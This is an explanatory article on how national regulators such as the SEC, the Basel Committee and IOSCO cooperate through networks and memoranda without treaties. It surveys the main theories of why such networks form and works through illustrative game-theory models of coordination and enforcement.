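# Transgovernmental regulatory networks: cooperation among national regulators without treaties

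## What a network of national regulators is

A transgovernmental network is a lasting pattern of direct dealings between parts of different governments, such as regulators, without close direction from cabinets or foreign ministries. Bank supervisors, securities commissions, competition authorities and environmental agencies all run such networks. They meet, exchange files, help with one another's investigations and draft common standards, mostly without a treaty.

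In October 2026, for instance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the French markets regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers, announced that they had agreed on how to consult each other and share information on investment firms active in both countries. According to EconoTimes' *SEC and French AMF agree framework for cross-border fund supervision* (2026), the SEC will now process registration applications from French asset managers seeking to work as investment advisers in the United States, including applications already pending. The agencies' chairs spoke for the arrangement, and neither the State Department nor the French foreign ministry is a party to it.

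### Networks and their neighbors

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye supplied the standard definition of transgovernmental relations in 1974, which the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter quotes in *Global Government Networks, Global Information Agencies, and Disaggregated Democracy* (2003). Relations are transgovernmental when parts of different governments deal with one another directly and their dealings are "not controlled or closely guided" by the cabinet or the chief executive's office. A single telephone call between two bank supervisors is a transgovernmental contact. Supervisors form a network when their contact continues over time, through regular meetings and an agreed procedure for requests.

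The definition rests on a view of the state as a set of separate agencies, courts and legislatures, each able to deal with its counterparts abroad. Slaughter calls this the disaggregated state. For example, the list of foreign partners in *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*, from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), has three entries for Japan: the Financial Services Agency, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. Each has joined the same multilateral arrangement in its own name.

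Scholars often discuss three networks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, drafts standards for supervising banks, including how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together securities regulators and runs the main arrangement through which they obtain evidence for one another. In the International Competition Network, antitrust authorities compare how they review mergers and try to make their enforcement more alike. All three work in fields that lack a global treaty. Trade has had one since the 1940s, but the first major attempt at a global competition regime failed with the Havana Charter in the same decade, and *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* recounts that later attempts have failed too.

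A treaty organization such as the World Trade Organization has states as its members and gets its powers from a treaty they ratified. The Basel Committee and IOSCO have no founding treaty, and their core members are agencies. The Basel Committee does have a secretariat in Switzerland, according to the record of a talk Slaughter gave in 2000, in de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (2000), *Governing the Global Economy through Government Networks*. Quebec's National Assembly incorporated IOSCO by a private bill, as Slaughter (1997) noted in *The Real New World Order*. Slaughter therefore overstates the point when she says, following other scholars, that such bodies have no headquarters or stationery.

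Regulators' networks and the G20 both lack a founding treaty, but they differ in who acts. At a G20 summit, presidents and prime ministers speak for their whole governments, and Keohane and Nye treated a meeting of heads of state that launches new initiatives as the model case of ordinary interstate politics. Political scientists call a forum like the G20 an informal intergovernmental organization. Cooperation under a memorandum of understanding can also be intergovernmental. The UK government's *UK-EU Memorandum of Understanding on Financial Services Cooperation* sets up a regular forum on financial regulation, much the same subject as the SEC's dealings with Paris, but the participants are the British government and the European Commission.

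Private bodies write international standards too. American regulators have joined the World Federation of Exchanges, which the survey chapter *Regulatory Networks* (2013) describes as "mostly private", and the International Accounting Standards Board, which it describes as "semi-private". A private body has no public authority to compel anyone, so its standards bind only where a government or a contract adopts them. Bodies that mix public and private members are common, and IOSCO itself has admitted stock exchanges alongside public commissions. At Slaughter's talk in 2000, a member of the audience objected that American agencies had always dealt with foreigners, and that the real novelty was the hybrid of public and private. Slaughter agreed that hybrids exist and can be effective, but argued that networks of officials still provide the power and legitimacy that new global structures need.

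Networks are less separate from treaty organizations and political leaders than these contrasts suggest. Slaughter's 2003 article covers regulators who work inside a treaty organization, such as officials on the committees of the OECD, the rich countries' economic policy forum. It also covers American and European officials who met under the New Transatlantic Agenda of 1995, a general agreement between their leaders, and regulators who organized themselves without either, such as the Basel Committee's members. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 started the Financial Stability Forum, a network of supervisors and other financial officials, in 1999. Whether a group counts as transgovernmental therefore depends on how much its political leaders decide. They can call for a meeting, as long as they leave the officials free to settle its content.

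### Treaties, soft law and memoranda

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Making one usually involves foreign ministries and, in many countries, a vote of the legislature. Soft law consists of standards, principles or guidance that participants say they will follow but are not legally required to. The Basel Committee's 1988 capital standards are soft law. The committee decides by consensus and its decisions have no formal legal force, but members put them into effect at home.

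A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written arrangement between agencies on how they will cooperate, and the agencies usually state in it that it does not bind them. The SEC and ECB's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), for example, concerns banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises and that also deal in certain derivatives in the United States. The two authorities call it a statement of intent that creates no legally binding obligations. They promise each other the fullest cooperation their laws permit, but either may refuse a request, after consultation, if helping would break the law that governs it, the request does not follow the memorandum's terms, the work would be disproportionate or would seriously disrupt the agency, or the law requires it to put some public interest first. An annex lists whom to contact.

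Agencies can draw up such documents quickly, partly because they can adapt existing texts, such as the annotated sample published by IOSCO (2010). Because an MOU is not a treaty, even a regulator below the national level can sign one. The US Constitution forbids the states to make treaties, but New York State's financial regulator has an MOU with the European Banking Authority on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency. PwC Legal (2026) advised its clients that this MOU was a statement of intent and not an enforceable agreement.

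A non-binding document can still have legal consequences. Under an SEC rule, a foreign firm may in some cases satisfy American requirements by obeying comparable rules at home, but the SEC cannot grant this "substituted compliance" until it has a memorandum or similar arrangement with the firm's home regulator. Similarly, when Québec's market regulator, the AMF, signed an MOU with Hong Kong's commission in October 2025, the commission added Québec to its list of acceptable inspection regimes, which makes it easier for Québec's portfolio managers to serve funds authorized in Hong Kong (AMF, 2025). In both cases the regulator controls entry to its own market and makes a promise to share information one condition of entry.

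### How powers at home reach abroad

A French investigator cannot order a bank in New York to hand over its records, but American law allows the SEC to do so on the investigator's behalf. Under the procedure in the SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance*, the foreign authority states that it is investigating a possible breach of the securities laws it administers. The SEC considers whether that authority could provide similar help in return, whether helping would harm the American public interest, and whether the information will stay confidential. If satisfied, the SEC may compel documents and testimony from any person or firm, including those it does not regulate, even where the conduct would be legal in the United States. Neither agency exercises power on the other's territory. The SEC's power to compel evidence comes from a domestic statute, section 21(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange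 Act of 1934, so no treaty is needed.

An MOU organizes the use of such powers but cannot create them. An agency that has no right to demand bank records at home cannot demand them for a foreign regulator. IOSCO's 2002 multilateral memorandum, which more than 100 regulators have signed, is therefore open only to those who can show that their national law lets them provide the help it requires. The SEC says this condition has given countries a reason to pass the missing legislation, so legislatures have an indirect role. Some cooperation also still uses treaties. When the SEC needs help from foreign criminal authorities, it can go through mutual legal assistance treaties, which the US Department of Justice administers.

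In *A New World Order*, Slaughter (2004) generalizes from cases like these using Nye's distinction between hard power, which changes what others do through rewards and threats, and soft power, which brings them to want the same thing. She argues that officials in a network have only soft power over one another, in the form of information, persuasion and the wish to stand well with colleagues. Once persuaded, each can use whatever hard power national law provides at home. Regulators can therefore often go straight to domestic implementation, whereas a treaty must first be negotiated and then turned into domestic law.

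The drawback of this shortcut is that nothing obliges an agency to take the domestic step. Slaughter called such agreements self-enforcing in her 1997 article, because each country enforces its own law better when the others carry out the agreement too. That is plausible when regulators are chasing the same fraudster across borders, but much less plausible when one country would gain from leaving its own firms alone while the others tighten their rules.

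### Information, enforcement, harmonization

Slaughter also sorts networks by what they do. In an information network, regulators exchange knowledge and experience. The US Environmental Protection Agency and its Dutch counterpart founded one for environmental inspectors, the International Network for Environmental Compliance and Enforcement, whose website offered training videos, newsletters and sets of principles. In an enforcement network, regulators help one another enforce national law, as securities commissions do when they obtain bank and brokerage records for each other under IOSCO's memorandum. In a harmonization network, regulators align national rules. The Basel Committee did this when it adopted common capital standards.

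The labels fit activities better than organizations, and a single project can move from one to another. The Nordic Financial Supervisory Authorities' *Joint statement on strengthened Nordic supervisory cooperation* (2026) commits five agencies to compare how they apply a European regulation on market abuse, which is an exchange of information, and to identify practices they could align, which is the beginning of harmonization.

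Slaughter had the most difficulty with information networks. She asked how "all the talking" turns into action, and acknowledged that more information is not always better. Part of her answer is that when everyone has too much to read, a survey of many countries' practice by a body of working regulators has more credibility than a single agency's opinion. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the influence of a survey is harder to verify than the use of a subpoena.

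### AI institutes and the evidence on networks

The conjecture matters a good deal for one of the newest networks. An AI institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, whether or not it has "safety" or "security" in its name. In November 2024 several governments linked their institutes as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It appears to be a transgovernmental network, since specialist officials with similar jobs deal directly with one another. But scholars built the theory on agencies that supervise banks, compel testimony and review mergers. A body that only studies and tests has no comparable power to put a shared conclusion into effect at home, so another regulator, a legislature or the AI companies themselves would have to act on it. Perhaps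 credibility can substitute for the compulsion that securities regulators use. Or perhaps the institutes resemble a scientific collaboration more than they resemble IOSCO, in which case the older theory would explain little about them.

The evidence on such questions is uneven. Slaughter acknowledged in 2004 that she could not systematically support her claims about networks' effects, because the networks differ so much in members, purpose and structure. She generalized from clusters of examples and left the testing to others. Theories like hers identify possible causes and where to look for them, but a plausible cause may turn out to be rare or weak. Bargaining models are stricter because their conclusions about what governments would do follow from assumed aims and alternatives, but a reader who doubts the assumed aims has no reason to accept the conclusions.

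Legal texts record exactly what agencies promised and the limits they set on those promises. The memorandum between the SEC and the ECB, for example, lists four grounds for refusing a request, but it does not show how often either agency has used them. Case histories describe what agencies actually do, and can follow a standard from a committee room into a national rulebook. Their weakness is selection, since researchers seldom study a committee that met twice and lapsed. Statistical studies cover many more countries and can compare members of a network with non-members, but they have to account for the fact that countries choose to join. A government may sign IOSCO's memorandum because it already plans to reform its securities law, in which case the reform would follow membership without being caused by it.

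The AI institutes' network is useful in a different way, because the theorists did not have it in mind when they wrote and so could not fit their ideas to it. But it is a single case and only two years old, whereas the Basel Committee had existed for fourteen years when it adopted its capital standards.

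## Theories of why regulators cooperate directly

Every government has a foreign ministry to deal with other governments, so a theory of regulators' networks has to explain why an agency would do that work itself. Scholars have proposed five main explanations since 1974. They disagree most about who takes the initiative: officials looking for allies, regulators whose targets have moved abroad, a dominant agency that wants other countries to adopt its rules, heads of government, or bureaucrats who want to keep their legislature out of the process.

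### Allies abroad for quarrels at home

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, used the frequent disagreements between a government's departments to explain contacts across borders, at a time when political scientists usually treated a state as a single actor with a single policy. In their account, as the policies of rich countries come to affect one another more, officials with similar jobs meet more often and get to know each other. Some find that a foreign counterpart shares their aims more than a rival department at home does. For instance, an environment ministry that is losing an argument with its own industry ministry can strengthen its case by agreeing on a position with environment ministries elsewhere.

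According to Slaughter's history of the field, Keohane and Nye distinguished such coalition-building from policy coordination, in which officials adjust their work to one another's. Coalitions are more disruptive than coordination, and Keohane and Nye cite a 1969 study of the UN's development work that gave many examples of departmental ministers, such as those for agriculture or education, using a UN agency's governing body to press for policies that contradicted their own government's policy toward the UN.

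International organizations help such coalitions form. Their meetings bring together officials who might otherwise never have discovered a common interest, and a secretariat that wants a coalition can plan meetings to encourage one. Membership also signals that governments accept the need for joint decisions in the field, which makes it easier for an official to justify dealing directly with foreign colleagues.

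The theory implies that a small country with a united government may get more out of transgovernmental dealings than its size suggests. In a dispute over American bases in Spain, the American government was divided while the Spanish government was fairly united. Keohane and Nye list Spain, Canada, Israel and Nationalist China among the countries that exploited such divisions to make up for their weakness.

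Coalitions are a better explanation for why contacts begin than for why they last. A group held together by personal acquaintance and a particular quarrel should fade when the people move on or the quarrel ends, yet the Basel Committee has survived many changes of personnel. A coalition also achieves little unless at least one member is strong enough at home to commit its whole government.

### Regulators whose targets have moved abroad

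Slaughter's 1997 article starts with the problem that regulators can no longer fully enforce their own laws, because capital, pollution and fraudsters cross borders easily while regulators' powers stop at the border. Governments could transfer authority to an international institution, but many politicians see that as a loss of sovereignty. Regulators can instead coordinate with foreign agencies that have the same problem. They need no new mandate for this, because they already handle fraud, tax evasion and pollution at home. The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the European Commission, for example, developed a practice called positive comity, in which each alerts the other to violations on the understanding that the responsible authority will act.

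We would therefore expect agencies to found networks themselves in fields where national law already exists and offenders cross borders. Slaughter acknowledged in 2003 that leaders can matter too. American and European leaders encouraged contacts between their officials through a series of agreements in the 1990s, but she judged that many of these networks were emerging anyway because officials needed them.

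Slaughter (2004) attributes three effects to networks: convergence, compliance with international agreements, and better cooperation. Harmonization networks openly aim to make national rules converge, but convergence can also be a by-product of other work. Agencies find it easier to help with a foreign investigation when both countries prohibit the same conduct, and officials who train foreign colleagues tend to teach their own methods. Slaughter adds that some regulators study the common model and knowingly keep a different rule, which she calls informed divergence. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a country that adopts the model and a country that rejects it can both count as successes. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to check whether officials in the country that rejected the model had examined it and had reasons for rejecting it.

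Compliance improves partly because networks train weak agencies. A government may ratify an environmental treaty in good faith and still break it because nobody in the ministry knows how to run an inspection. On cooperation, Slaughter argues that some problems respond better to comparison with peers than to commands. Members of a network can then set standards jointly and share information about how they are doing, which she calls the Weight Watchers model. Other problems, such as corruption, begin with failures of domestic government. A network has an advantage here because the officials who must carry out a solution help design it.

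Slaughter argues that reputation and professional norms lead officials to keep promises even when doing so is inconvenient. Officials who meet year after year learn which colleagues are reliable, and those who value their colleagues' good opinion have a reason not to disappoint them. A network can add to the pressure by setting conditions for joining and staying. This argument is strongest where colleagues can see a failure, such as an unanswered request for bank records, and weak where they can't, as when a supervisor quietly applies a capital standard loosely.

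In much of the argument about reputation, Slaughter also describes what networks could do if governments deliberately built them up. She had earlier hoped for even more. In strategy+business, she recalled that in the 1997 article she had described networks as "a kind of panacea" and had expected the United Nations and the World Trade Organization (WTO) to become much less important.

### Exporting rules

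In 2002, the legal scholar Kal Raustiala examined networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators and traced their growth to three causes. Governments had come to regulate more at home, so they had more specialist agencies enforcing laws. Economic interdependence meant that more of the conduct these agencies regulated crossed borders. New technology made it cheaper for them to stay in touch. Much of this is compatible with Slaughter's account, but Raustiala paid more attention to inequality among the members. He argued that the need to enforce national law had done much to bring agencies together, but that their networks also served regulatory export, the spread of a powerful regulator's rules and methods to other countries.

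The SEC is the clearest case in Slaughter's summary of Raustiala's findings. A securities regulator told Raustiala that a main result of the SEC's networking was the spread of the "regulatory gospel" of American law, which includes strict rules against insider trading, compulsory disclosure, and government oversight of brokers and exchanges. By 2004 the SEC was running two annual institutes that trained hundreds of foreign regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered foreign officials more than 20 courses and used its training to showcase American firms' technology. US antitrust agencies posted staff for months or years in countries from Poland to New Zealand.

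American agencies worked to export their regulatory systems because a foreign regulator with a compatible system extends their own reach. Many of the regulators that adopted these systems were starting from scratch and wanted help from an agency with long experience.

Raustiala used the economic idea of network effects to explain how a rule might keep spreading. A product has network effects when each new user makes it more useful to the others, as with telephones. If securities regulators begin to adopt a common procedure for requesting bank records, a regulator that uses it alone gains nothing, but the eleventh adopter can exchange records with ten others, and each of them gains a partner. Five adopters can form 10 pairs, and ten can form 45. Joining becomes more attractive as membership grows, so a latecomer may accept a procedure it considers second-best because everyone else already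 uses it.

An agency that oversees a very large market starts with an advantage in this process, because many others want to deal with it whatever procedure it uses. The mechanism is much weaker for rules that work even if other countries don't adopt them. For example, a country gains little from copying a foreign limit on river pollution merely because others have copied it.

Raustiala expected the degree of convergence to depend on how much one agency dominates its field. In Slaughter's judgment, the SEC clearly does, but the Justice Department has a strong competitor in the European Commission, and the EPA came later to its field than many European agencies. Antitrust law has accordingly formed clusters. An American Bar Association report quoted by Slaughter describes Mexico as moving toward the American model, countries across Europe toward the EU's, and smaller Asian trading nations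 toward those of Japan and Korea. Trade or shared history could have produced the same clusters without any network.

Raustiala argued that networks fill gaps where a treaty is politically impossible, but would not replace treaties. He held that they also make later treaties easier to negotiate, because national rules have already moved closer together, and that they help governments comply with existing treaties by training officials.

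The International Competition Network illustrates the gap-filling, but it also suggests that a government has less reason to negotiate a treaty once a network gives it most of what it wants. The United States differed so much from other countries over antitrust that it had a great deal to lose in multilateral negotiations, and Slaughter reports that its antitrust authorities promoted networks as the alternative. A senior Bush administration official proposed the International Competition Network, and authorities from more than 65 states soon joined.

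Manulak and Snidal (2021), in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, note that Raustiala also specified when a network is most likely to take a treaty's place. This is when regulatory power is moderately unequal, national rules differ moderately, and governments are somewhat reluctant to change their domestic arrangements. The middle range makes sense because governments that already agree can easily sign a treaty, while those that are very far apart will struggle to agree even on soft law. The critique in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* starts from conflicts of interest among regulators.

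### Leaders above, agencies below

Manulak and Snidal start with the cost of communication. In November 1866 the US secretary of state, William Seward, sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost three times his annual salary. Long-distance communication remained costly or unreliable for much of the following century, so governments concentrated their dealings in a few places such as Geneva and New York. Permanent missions there reported to foreign ministries, which decided what to pass on to other departments. International secretariats employed technical experts because experts in different capitals could not easily confer. Jet travel, cheap calls and email have since removed much of the reason for this arrangement.

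Governments increasingly use an arrangement that has been called "hierarchy plus networks". Heads of government, or ministers who can commit a state, meet in informal forums such as the G20 and decide what they want. Specialist departments and agencies then work out among themselves how to do it. Leaders have to supply political information about what their countries are willing to commit to, while experts supply the technical information. Leaders cannot follow the experts' discussions closely, and insisting on frequent approvals would stifle the exchange that makes the network useful. Officials can also take the initiative when they see that a summit has created an opening, citing its decisions to justify their own project.

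Foreign ministries lose influence under this arrangement because leaders and agencies can both deal with other countries without them. Leaders gain influence because they can choose which countries take part. They can also give the task to a different agency when circumstances change, since no treaty or statute names a lead agency.

Manulak and Snidal's main case is the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which governments help one another intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush proposed it in a speech in May 2003, and eleven countries established it in Madrid two weeks later. It has no treaty, headquarters or secretariat. High-level political meetings take place every five years, and an experts' group from 21 countries meets annually. Defense ministries or operational agencies often lead the delegations. The participants rely on email, telephones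 and a password-protected website that the German government maintains. Manulak and Snidal chose the initiative as a hard case for their theory because governments guard intelligence about weapons closely.

The case shows that leaders and specialist agencies can divide the work in this way even in an unpromising field. It is weaker evidence that cheap communication caused them to do so. Treaty organizations also had email in 2003, and the United States, which led the design, wanted to avoid formal bureaucracy, which could have produced much the same result. The explanation also fits the Basel Committee poorly, because the committee dates from 1974, when its members had jets and telephones but no email. The theory also excludes networks that handle fairly settled technical questions directly between departments, which make up much of what Slaughter described.

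Still, their model fits one of Slaughter's own examples. The Carnegie Endowment's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000), a summary of a talk she gave that year, recounts the American response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury secretary contacted their foreign counterparts to coordinate an interest-rate cut, and the administration did not work through the State Department. But the summary also describes President Clinton as confronting the crisis through these networks, which makes the networks look more like a leader's tool than something regulators started themselves.

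### Keeping the legislature out

In *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), Roger asked why so many international bodies lack a treaty, a question he returned to in his book *The Origins of Informality* (2020). He calls these bodies informal intergovernmental organizations, a term that covers both the Basel Committee and the G20. Most earlier scholars held that governments choose informality when a problem calls for speed, flexibility or secrecy. Roger objected that bodies dealing with the same problem, such as money laundering or banking, often differ in form from region to region, and he looked for the reason inside the governments that founded them.

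Part of his answer concerns independent agencies, such as central banks and securities commissions. An agency that cannot control a problem that starts abroad needs foreign help, partly because politicians may intervene if the problem continues. A treaty, however, would bring legislators, diplomats and lawyers into its affairs. An informal arrangement needs no elaborate ratification or special budget, so the agency can cooperate and still keep control. According to Roger, the central banks and regulators that created the Basel Committee all wanted an informal body for this reason.

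Antitrust moved toward treaty-based cooperation for a while. Competition agencies had preferred informal contacts, but from the 1980s antitrust increasingly overlapped with trade policy, and trade officials and foreign ministries became involved. These more political departments were much more willing to bring antitrust into the WTO, but resistance from developing countries defeated the attempt.

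Elected politicians may also settle for an informal body when a treaty might not be ratified. Roger argues that they prefer treaties, because a treaty brings prestige and constrains their successors, but in some countries many actors, known as veto players, can block ratification. In the 1940s, domestic opposition to a proposed International Trade Organization led American policymakers to build up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) instead. European governments may have preferred something more formal, but they needed the United States. Roger expects the most powerful governments to decide when governments disagree about form. The example fits his theory imperfectly because the GATT was itself a treaty, and he treats a non-binding founding agreement as the most important mark of an informal organization.

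Roger tested the theory on 90 organizations that 25 OECD countries created between 1950 and 2005. He scored each delegate to the founding negotiations +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 otherwise. He then averaged the scores within each delegation and weighted the delegations by their countries' GDP, as a rough measure of bargaining power. Suppose two countries negotiate and one has three-quarters of their combined GDP. If it sends only central bankers and the other sends only diplomats, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

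A rise of one standard deviation in this score raised the probability of an informal organization by about 20 percent, the largest effect in the study. A similar rise in domestic constraints raised it by about 13 percent. Governments were less likely to choose informality where members would be tempted to cheat. They also tended to choose formal organizations where an issue called for secrecy, which is the opposite of what earlier theorists expected.

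The other four explanations rest on cases and examples, so a test of this size is an advantage. *Soft governance* (2016), Roger's doctoral dissertation, supplements the test by tracing the origins of the International Monetary Fund, the GATT and the International Competition Network. But the makeup of a delegation may reflect a choice leaders have already made, because a government that wants an informal body has good reason to send regulators to negotiate it. Roger also takes the demand for cooperation as given, so his theory predicts what legal form a body will have but explains much less about whether regulators will cooperate at all.

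Roger, Snidal and Vabulas (2023), in *The importance of rational institutionalism in the analysis of informal international institutions*, restrict Roger's theory to advanced democracies since the Second World War. A review article about Roger's book *The origins of informality*, published under the same title, raises the possibility that other countries will create or strengthen independent agencies to take part in informal organizations. In those countries, informal organizations would be a cause of agency independence, not a result of it as in Roger's theory.

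### Predictions to check against the evidence

Roger and colleagues regard technology and domestic politics as complementary explanations, and a single network may well have several causes. But the theories differ on points that a researcher can check. If regulators wanted to escape their politicians' control, regulators should have dominated the founding delegations. If leaders set the direction, a summit statement should precede the agencies' work, and the agencies should cite it. Slaughter's and Raustiala's theories are harder to distinguish, because both start with agencies that need help to enforce their laws. If Raustiala is right, the rules that members adopt should come mostly from the dominant regulator. Not all the theorists said who would join a network or what would count against their views, so several entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

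| Theory | Who starts the network | Who joins | What the network does | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keohane and Nye | Officials who know one another and want allies in disputes at home | Departments with similar interests, often ones that already meet in an international organization | Coordinates policy and strengthens its members' hands at home | Members have no rivals at home, or the group long outlasts its founders and their disputes |
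| Slaughter | Agencies that cannot enforce their own law alone | Agencies with matching duties in other countries | Shares information, helps with enforcement, aligns rules and trains weak members | Members openly ignore common standards and lose no standing with their colleagues |
| Raustiala | Agencies with laws to enforce, often led by a dominant one | Agencies that want training or partners, at a growing rate as membership rises | Spreads the dominant agency's rules, fills gaps between treaties and eases later ones | Members adopt the dominant agency's rules no more often than similar non-members |
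| Manulak and Snidal | Leaders meeting in an informal forum, or officials who cite its decisions | Specialist departments and agencies of countries that support the leaders' goals | Carries out those goals with little or no secretariat | Agencies act without reference to any leaders' decision, or foreign ministries run the network |
| Roger | Independent agencies in powerful democracies, or politicians who lack the votes for a treaty | Governments that accept the legal form the most powerful members prefer | Allows cooperation without ratification and leaves agencies in control | Political departments that could easily ratify a treaty choose an informal body anyway |

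## Bargaining models of when cooperation without treaties holds

Regulators can have good reasons to start a network and still fail to keep the agreements they make in it. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that such failures are predictable. He and several other scholars have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to distinguish agreements that regulators can keep among themselves from those that need something stronger.

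### Regulators who answer to their own countries

Verdier argues that regulators are tied to domestic constituencies, such as a country's banks, because laws limit what they may do and politicians can hold them to account. These constraints, in his view, keep them from pursuing whatever policy would be best for the world. A committee of specialists can therefore divide along national lines, much as a conference of diplomats would.

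This matters because a common standard rarely suits everyone equally. Antitrust authorities, for example, may all want a single rule on whether manufacturers can set retail prices for their goods, but each would prefer its own existing rule. In a broad negotiation, governments can settle such disputes by trading across issues. The legal scholar Robert Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, illustrates Verdier's point with offshore financial centers, which attract business by regulating lightly. Rich countries could persuade one to adopt strict fraud rules by subsidizing another part of its economy, but a securities commission has no subsidies to offer. Verdier expects regulators in this position either to weaken the standard or to accept the one that powerful states favor.

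Regulators still face difficulties after they adopt a standard, because domestic firms press their own regulator to apply it loosely. A regulator who gives in can gain at the expense of those who don't. Because a network can do little to monitor or punish its members, Verdier expects compliance with its standards to break down over time.

Networks should therefore do well with coordination problems, in which each party gains by matching the others and has no reason to depart once they match. They should have trouble with distributive conflict, where the parties want different standards, and with enforcement problems, where each party gains by breaking an agreement the others keep. Verdier found this pattern in banking, securities and antitrust, although Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defended the networks' record.

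Slaughter counted informality and specialization among the attractions of networks. Verdier argues that they are weaknesses, because informality leaves nobody to impose penalties and specialization prevents regulators from trading concessions across issues. His claim about domestic constituencies is more open to doubt, because independent agencies exist partly to resist political pressure, and a central bank with a secure budget can go against the wishes of its country's commercial banks more easily than a ministry can.

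### Choosing between two standards

Suppose regulators in countries A and B must each choose standard X or standard Y for the layout of company accounts. Investors in both countries benefit if the standards match. A's firms already use something close to X and B's firms something close to Y, so each country saves money if the other one switches. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and do not come from Verdier. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

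| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both have adopted X, switching alone would reduce A's payoff from 3 to 0 and B's from 2 to 0. A match on X therefore holds without a treaty or a penalty, and so does a match on Y. Each match is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone. But A gets 1 more from a match on X than from one on Y, and B gets 1 more from a match on Y, so they have reason to disagree about which to choose. This game is called the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a ballet or a boxing match.

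When two regulators hold out for different standards, both can end up worse off than if one had conceded. Suppose each insists on its favorite standard with probability 0.6 and gives way with probability 0.4. These are the only probabilities other than 0 and 1 at which neither could do better by changing its own. The two then choose the same standard only 48 percent of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other's favorite.

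A transfer of 0.5 from the winner to the loser would leave both with 2.5 and end the quarrel, but Verdier thinks specialized regulators usually can't make this kind of trade. A powerful country can also end the quarrel by committing to X before B chooses. B then gets 2 by following and 0 by refusing.

Ahdieh accepts that many regulatory disputes have this structure but rejects Verdier's conclusion. In his view, Verdier wrongly separates distributive conflict from coordination, because the parties still prefer matching on either standard to not matching, and have no reason to cheat once they match. They may still fail to coordinate because neither knows what the other will do, and Ahdieh argues that networks are well suited to resolving this uncertainty. Regulators who meet regularly learn how firmly their colleagues hold a position. When there are many countries, each one that adopts X gives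 the others a reason to expect X. A network can also publicize one standard until it becomes a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an outcome that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

A network can also make it less embarrassing to concede. Licht (1999), in *Games Commissions Play*, suggested that a small country would find it more respectable to yield to IOSCO than to the SEC. In one of his examples, the International Accounting Standards Committee, a private body, considered adopting the American rules on financial instruments in the late 1990s to win the SEC's support. Its members voted the proposal down, apparently because the rules were American.

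Ahdieh is right that a match needs no enforcement once the parties have reached it. But reaching it can take years, and he acknowledges that a network may be too slow for some purposes. The parties can also settle on a poor standard and be unable to leave it. Even if A and B would each get 4 by moving together to a new standard, Z, neither would gain by moving alone.

Because the game is symmetric, it also hides the bargaining power of the country that needs an agreement less. *International regulatory interaction* objects that models of this type assume both states care equally about coordination, when one may want it much more than the other. Suppose B's home market is large enough that B gets 2.5 from using Y alone. B will then never accept X, which gives it only 2. A has to move to Y or go without a match, and B gets the standard it wants either way.

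### Keeping a strict rule

In an enforcement problem, by contrast, each country can gain by applying an agreed rule laxly. Suppose A and B have agreed to make their banks hold more capital. If both regulators apply the rule strictly, each country gets 3 from a safer financial system. If both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is lax, its country attracts business from the other and gets 5, while the other gets 0. These numbers are also only illustrative.

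| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is lax | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B is strict, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being strict too. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. A is therefore lax whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so in a single round both get 1 although both could have had 3. An organization that always detected cheating and fined the cheat more than 2 would remove the temptation, but a network of regulators usually has no power to fine its members.

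But regulators interact repeatedly, and the prospect of future rounds can partly replace a fine as a deterrent to cheating. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If δ is 0.8, a benefit in the next round is worth 80 percent of the same benefit now. Let q be the chance in each round that the partner detects cheating. If the partner detects it, both countries are lax in every later round.

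A country that stays strict expects 3 in every round, and the total value of this is:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A country that cheats once gets 5 now. From the next round on, it faces permanent laxity with probability q and continued strictness with probability 1 − q. Its total is:

5 + δ × [q × 1/(1 − δ) + (1 − q) × 3/(1 − δ)]

Strictness lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives:

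3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(3 − 2q)

This simplifies to δ(1 + q) ≥ 1, or:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If the partner always detects cheating, q is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If it detects cheating only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 0.8. If it never detects cheating, the threshold is 1, so no government that discounts the future at all will stay strict. A country that plans to keep cheating until its partner notices faces the same threshold as one that cheats once.

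The result depends on several assumptions. There are two countries, the payoffs stay the same, and neither country knows of a final round. Each country either notices its partner's cheating in the round when it happens or never does. It cannot infer cheating from its own losses, and it never makes a false accusation. If it sometimes did, an honest misunderstanding could end cooperation for good, and regulators might prefer a milder punishment, which would deter less. The threshold shows only when strictness can last if both countries expect it, because two countries that expect each other to be lax will remain lax however patient they are.

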